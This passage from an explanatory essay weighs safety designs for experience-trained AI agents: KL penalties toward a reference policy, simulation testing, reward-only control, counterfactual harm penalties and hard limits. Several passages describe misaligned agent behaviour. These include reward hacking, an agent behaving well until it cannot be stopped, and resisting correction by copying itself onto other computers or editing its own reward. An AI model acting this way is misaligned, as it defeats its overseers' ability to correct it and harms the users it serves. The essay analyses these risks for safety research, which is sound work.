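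The penalty now gives the agent a reason to act as people would, which Byrnes says such agents lack. The agent may still learn about people purely as facts. The strength of that reason depends on beta and on how much reward is at stake.

Two-player Hanabi has only 20 possible moves, all of which are easy to put into words, but the currents in a robot's motors are not easy to describe. Someone has to build a translator from actions to text, and the reference policy can't take account of anything the translation leaves out. For example, "open the valve" may be routine or fatal depending on what is in the pipe. A capable agent could also learn to favour actions whose descriptions sound harmless. Silver and Sutton expect agents to act through machine interfaces and reason in non-human languages, which would both make translation harder.

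A language model is also an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues' argument about unfamiliar situations applies to it. An agent trained this way learns its skills from scratch, but its restraint comes from the model's knowledge of danger, which the model learned from human text. That might be a good compromise, but it isn't the "No imitation" design that Ineffable's investors describe.

#### A policy trained to be safe in simulation

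Developers who want no human behaviour could first train a cautious policy in a simulator. A common method maximises reward while limiting the expected number of unwanted events, such as collisions. The resulting policy could then serve as the reference for training in the real world.

Silver bases his case for safety on simulation. He told WIRED that developers will be able to see in simulation how an agent behaves towards others, including lesser intelligences. Ravi Mhatre, whose venture capital firm backs the company, believes this may be a better route to aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour, a view nearly opposite to Byrnes's.

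Whether testing the reference policy is useful depends on whether the penalty caps the increase in each outcome's probability or only an average over outcomes. Suppose developers want the probability of a disaster to stay below one in a million, and the penalty lets the agent make any event at most 100 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The reference policy's disaster rate must then be below 10^-8. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million runs without a disaster, which might be feasible in a simulator. A KL budget of 10 nats caps only the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Guaranteeing a disaster probability below even 1% would then require a reference rate below 10^-400, which no amount of testing could confirm.

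The runs also cover only the hazards in the simulator. Someone has to include pedestrians and penalize hitting them, so the knowledge of danger comes from whoever builds the simulator and sets the penalties. A clean record is also less convincing if the agent can plan well. Byrnes warns that such an agent, if it had the wrong goal, would have good reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped.

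#### A pessimistic imitator

The pessimistic imitator comes closest to the refusal that the other learned candidates lack, because when its hypotheses disagree, it continues to consult the demonstrators who taught it what is dangerous.

A reference policy does badly on useful novelty if it is designed never to make an act more likely than its demonstrators would. A plan that they would come up with once in 10^30 attempts adds at least 69 nats to the KL divergence, and possibly many more. Even if developers could build such a policy for human behaviour, an agent that learns for years would need people on call throughout.

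### Could the reward or hard limits do the job alone?

Silver and Sutton propose controlling an agent through its reward, without a reference policy. A neural network would combine measured signals into a reward that suits the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the network would adjust the formula over time using the user's reports of satisfaction. If an agent began turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also expect real-world experiments to take time, which may slow any attempt by AI to improve itself.

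Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* replies that an agent with the fitness reward could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise for ever. Developers would normally spot such behaviour, switch the agent off and change the reward. Byrnes agrees that this works well today and will for a while, but it stops working when an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' corrections as an obstacle. Once the agent has copied itself onto other computers or edited its own reward, it is too late to correct it.

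Their disagreement is largely about whether mistakes will become visible before agents can hide them. Hacks by current models are often easy to see, which favours Silver and Sutton for now. Ivison and colleagues' model, for example, wrote that its solution "cheats". Golechha and colleagues' experiments are less reassuring, because models reasoned honestly in writing and then hacked anyway.

A reward can include its own safety term. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) subtracts a penalty for harm, and counts a treatment as harmful if it turns out worse for the patient than a baseline treatment would have. In the paper's invented example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of those choices harm the patient. Choosing surgery only the first time gives 29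 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

This penalty applies to results, so it doesn't punish an action for being unusual. But people still have to choose the baseline and the outcome that counts. They also have to assume how closely a patient's outcome with surgery is related to the same patient's outcome without it, which no data can show because nobody observes both. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average, and outcomes under each treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If a patient's two possible outcomes are unrelated, surgery harms 36% of patients. If they have a correlation of 0.9, it harms 13%. Li, Wu and Shi advise trying a range of correlations to see how much the answer changes.

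The other alternative is a hard limit, which removes an action altogether. It has the same effect as a reference policy that gives forbidden actions zero probability and treats all the others alike, with beta close to zero. Hard limits suit dangers that designers can name in advance, such as exceeding a maximum dose. They are much less useful against harm that an agent causes through a series of permitted actions, and an agent that discovers new technology will have options that nobody listed.

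Byrnes would prefer a reward function that makes kindness and following norms worthwhile in themselves, as something in the human brain seems to do for most people. Nobody yet knows how that part of the brain works. Byrnes has been trying to find out, but doesn't claim to have a solution.

A KL penalty toward a reference policy can count against a plan the agent has never tried, which is an advantage over correcting the reward later. Agents that plan usually judge a new plan by a learned estimate of its value, and experience can correct that estimate only after they carry out the plan. A planner like piKL, from the Diplomacy experiments, subtracts the KL penalty while it is still choosing a plan. For an agent trained from scratch, this helps only if the reference policy already gives the untried plan a low probability.
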